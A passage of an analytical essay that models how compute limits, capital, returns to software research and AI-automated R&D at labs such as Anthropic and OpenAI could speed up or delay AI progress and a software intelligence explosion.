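Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after 2028. For example, if the pace halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would be a year late, and one due four years later would be four years late.

### Evidence for and against the estimate

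Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line, as the theory predicts, and a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and they don't consider results from two families decisive.

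The line also flattened slightly at the top. If that reflects diminishing returns, the delays are longer. In a projection that allows for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

The model's most disputed assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, because additional researchers, human or artificial, can't speed up progress without more compute. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving the growth rate of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. That variant has OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't test what would happen if AI increased research labor much faster.

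Past data can't settle the question, because compute, staff and spending all grew together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms makes up part of the loss.

The forecast's starting point is also out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By spring 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although it considers measurements above that level unreliable. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach one month of work (about 167 hours) in early 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would hardly delay that milestone,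 though it could still delay harder ones by years.

OpenAI's published spending plans also grew during 2026, but only the growth rate matters in the model. If OpenAI spends more in 2027 but reaches the same level in 2030, its spending will grow more slowly after 2027.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards because each gain takes more compute than the last. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. A developer would need between eight and nine years to increase its compute that much if it grew fivefold a year, and about 41 years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

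Reinforcement learning has also produced gains, but Ord thinks it scales poorly too. In his view, most of the improvement comes from letting models reason for longer, which raises the cost of every answer. He also argues that the method works best on tasks where a computer can check the result. He thought laboratories could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore expected little slowing in 2026.

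Epoch AI's results so far show no slowdown. In a September 2026 *Data Insights* entry, it reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is still growing quickly.

These results can't refute Ord's forecast, because its date has not arrived, but they do count against the idea that progress had to slow once pre-training stopped growing quickly. Ord's partial reply is that benchmark scores can keep rising when developers spend more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress in top scores came from more expensive models, which supports him. If he is right, a shortage of money would first affect how often customers could afford the best performance, even while top scores kept rising.

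### Revenue as a forecasting anchor

Forecasters can extrapolate revenue instead of compute or test scores. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used revenue as one anchor for its forecasts in August 2026. In the simplest version of this method, forecasters choose a level of revenue that only very capable AI could earn and estimate when companies will reach it.

Suppose that level is $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is $108 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so it would have to grow about 93-fold. At fivefold growth a year, close to the third-quarter rate, it would reach $10 trillion in mid-2029. At the 2.6-fold growth that forecasts for 2027 imply, it would get there in mid-2031, and at 1.5-fold growth in late 2037.

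Revenue has an advantage over a benchmark because customers have to find a model useful enough to pay for it. It also reflects slow adoption, which a forecast based on compute leaves out. But revenue can understate progress when price cuts reduce it while models improve, and overstate progress when customers spend heavily on tools that do little for their own earnings. If a laboratory reserved its best model for its own research, capability could also rise quickly with little immediate effect on sales.

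## Capital before and during a software-driven intelligence explosion

The longest delay estimates assume that researchers need ever more compute for experiments to keep improving algorithms. That assumption would no longer hold in a software intelligence explosion, because AI systems would take over AI research and improve algorithms at an accelerating rate on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

Lack of money could hinder a software-driven intelligence explosion before it starts or while it is happening. To get an AI that can do AI research, a laboratory may first have to pay for several more generations of models, each more expensive than the last. Once the explosion begins, better algorithms may require more chips than the laboratory has.

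The cost of reaching automated research depends mostly on how many model generations remain. Suppose the present generation cost $10 billion to develop and each new one costs four times as much as the last. One more generation would then cost $40 billion, and three more would cost $840 billion in total. Anthropic's cash of roughly $250 billion would pay for two generations but not three.

### How much AI research AI already does

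Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI use, to AL5, full automation. In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

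Anthropic calculated these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The index also measures shares of work rather than the speed of research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

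People's attention is already a limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. More efficient AI does more work per chip on tasks it can already do, while more capable AI takes over tasks that previously only people could do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so extra work on the automated ones adds little while people are still slow at the others. Efficiency comes from better algorithms, but capability has so far also come from bigger training runs. How much capital a laboratory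 needs before an intelligence explosion therefore depends on whether automating the remaining tasks requires a larger model or only a better-trained one.

### Whether the pace has doubled

The best outside evidence on the pace of development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall estimate was a doubling of the pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

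Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the estimate covers well-specified tasks, but research includes many tasks that nobody can specify well. The estimate also depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace.

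Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

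METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. But Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, so its researchers and their agents had far more compute for experiments. METR's result shows that AI can speed up research while budgets keep growing. It does not show how fast Anthropic would have advanced with the chips it had in 2025.

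Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and has ordered compute for years ahead, so it has arranged much of the money for at least one more generation of models. A lack of capital could stop Anthropic from automating its research only if automation takes several more generations, or if its suppliers fail to deliver.

### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do AI research, each improvement might make the next one come sooner. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in 2025.

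The answer depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, for example, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research goes twice as fast. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling takes more research. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes

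2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. This is less than one if *r* is above 1, so progress accelerates even though the laboratory buys no chips. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
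|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | equally long | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

The tenth doubling takes about eight days if *r* is 2 and more than two months if *r* is 1.2. Progress accelerates in the second case too, but hardly enough to call it an explosion. The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the last column would be one-sixth as long.

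### Estimates of *r*

When algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of the first divided by that of the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which puts *r* at 1, on the boundary.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress that they cite imply different values of *r*. If research effort tripled each year, efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year would put *r* at about 0.8, gains of 3.5-fold at 1.1 and gains of tenfold at 2.1. (Here *r* is the logarithm of the efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the growth in research effort.) The tenfold estimate may partly reflect faster growth in research effort, which would lower *r*. Existing data are not enough to determine whether *r* is above or below 1.

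Davidson and Houlden (2025) modeled the size of an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Besides *r*, their results depend on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over research, how much AI researchers duplicate one another's work and how far software can improve. In the summary that Forethought published, they estimated about a 60 percent chance that software gains alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

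Three years of progress here includes the usual gains from both compute and software. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, three years of progress is a gain of about 1,700-fold, or almost eleven doublings. With *r* at 1.2, this gain would take more than three years if the first doubling took six months, but only about six and a half months if the first doubling took one month. Much of the disagreement about an explosion may therefore be about how fast progress would be at the start.

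*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* illustrates the effect of larger gains with an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He estimates that a millionfold gain in software might turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed, each also much more capable. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

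### How strong the feedback was in 2026

People still direct most AI research, so for now a 1 percent gain in software efficiency increases research effort by less than 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the size of this increase.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

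They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The leading models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent and any benefit was hard to detect. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to about 0.56 percent more research effort, which is too little for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute.

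The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would make the true loop weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to add more than the last. The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model in autumn 2026 said they were about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling of research effort would pass the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 points higher.

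These surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. In METR's later findings, staff reported a twelvefold gain in individual productivity, but Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. The two can differ this much because a programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still have to wait a week for an experiment.

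There is also evidence that AI agents soon stop making much progress on a given problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People could speed up training by 1 percent for about $2,500 of labor. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending ten times as much on the same agents would probably have achieved little more.

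Revenue can help AI progress accelerate when the software loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of the software loop is added to that of the economic loops, in which better AI earns money that buys more compute and data. Progress accelerates if the total is above one, so if the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops have to supply more than 0.44. In that case, the laboratory would still need customers or investors during the acceleration, and would have to wait for new chips to arrive.

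### Whether experiments would hold back AI researchers

The calculation with *r* assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Critics object that researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a thousand researchers sharing one cluster may not get much more done than a hundred.

A simple formula for research output shows what is at stake:

output = (½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labor^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*.

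Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. Labor, compute and output all start at 1. The table shows output when labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

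With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers can only double the speed of research, so an explosion would stall unless the laboratory bought more chips. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in labor makes research 30 times as fast. Any elasticity below 1 sets a ceiling, but at 0.9 that ceiling is 512 times the starting speed, so software might reach its own limits first.

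Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labor and compute are good substitutes, a company should shift its spending strongly towards whichever gets cheaper.

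In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, so when the price of compute halves relative to that of labor, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per researcher. Substitution this easy makes a software-driven intelligence explosion possible if returns to research are also high enough.

Their other model assumes that researchers have to test methods near the scale of the largest models, so progress depends on the number of large experiments a laboratory can afford rather than its total compute. Although computing became cheaper, models grew so fast that the price of each large experiment rose faster than wages. This model gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing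 without extra experiments.

The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance, since both estimates are more than two standard errors from 1. The opposite results come from the choice of model. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the basic model. But accounting for the size of training runs changed that model's estimate, which should not have happened if the model were right.

The data on research compute are particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the basic estimate would still hold. The assumption is a bigger problem for the other model, because it makes the number of large experiments the same in every observation. The headcounts also include staff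 who don't do research.

### Replies to the compute objection

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also co-authored, calls their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give research teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

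Eth and Davidson had already responded to the objection by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model of large experiments, however, better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so an experiment near that scale still takes the same share of the cluster. The dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models.

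Past algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to progress during an intelligence explosion. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic improvements help only models trained with a lot of compute. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once a laboratory stopped adding chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have found such methods because their compute was growing, which gave them little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work in small training runs.

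### The revenue AI researchers displace

Running AI researchers has a cost even on chips that a laboratory has already paid for, because the same chips could serve customers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. That share should rise if laboratories spend more on running AI researchers and less on wages.

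OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI did not give the share itself, but it must have been 1 percent or less at the start, since a share can't exceed 100 percent.

A laboratory gains by moving compute from customers to research as long as faster progress is worth more than the lost sales. Those losses would be large at Anthropic, where each dollar of compute used to serve paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue in the first half of 2026. A laboratory would presumably first cut off free users and the customers who paid least per unit of compute.

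If Anthropic went further and dropped every paying customer, its research would gain at most 37 percent more compute, because those customers used at most 27 percent of the total (27 ÷ 73). If progress rose in proportion, a year's work would take a little under nine months. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would lose about $50 billion of revenue to finish about three months early.

That is about 3 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in its share offering. The company would have to believe that a three-month lead would add more than 3 percent to its value, plus enough to make up for customers who never came back. Today this looks like a bad trade, partly because more research compute probably brings less than proportional gains. It would look much better during an explosion with *r* well above 1, because when software efficiency doubles every few weeks, a three-month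 lead amounts to several doublings.

Reserves would cover an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months. With no revenue, OpenAI could keep spending at its third-quarter rate until about the end of 2027. Anthropic's reserves would cover its existing compute contracts until about spring 2029. If they also had to cover staff and other cash costs, which we guess at $15 billion a year, they would last until about the end of 2028.

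These dates assume that neither company orders more compute or loses access to financing. Anthropic could lose some financing, because Google can tie part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A laboratory is therefore more likely to reduce its sales than to stop them. It could also keep its newest model for research and continue selling older ones, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026, when it had three stronger unreleased models.

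### When the software gains run out

Software can't become more efficient forever on the same chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two other feedback loops that could continue after software gains slow. AI could design better chips, or it could improve and expand the whole chain of production, including chip factories. Both loops could start more gradually than a software explosion but eventually become very fast.

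Both also need capital. A better chip design is of little use until a manufacturer mass-produces the chips, and a new advanced factory now takes four to five years to build. AI might shorten that time, but someone would still have to pay for land, machinery and electricity before the factory produced anything. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, while an expansion of the whole production chain would involve many countries and industries. In the second case, a laboratory could no longer finance its progress mainly from its own cash, because its suppliers would have to invest as well.

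How easily a laboratory could raise money for new chips after a software-driven intelligence explosion would depend partly on which abilities had improved. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow skills that a computer can easily check, such as writing software or proving theorems. The laboratory might then have far better algorithms but only slightly higher revenue, and it would have to ask investors to pay for chip factories before most businesses had found a use for its AI. If AI had instead improved at most kinds of work, each existing chip could do far more work that customers would pay for. Investors would then have good reason to finance new chips, and construction would probably limit growth more than money would.
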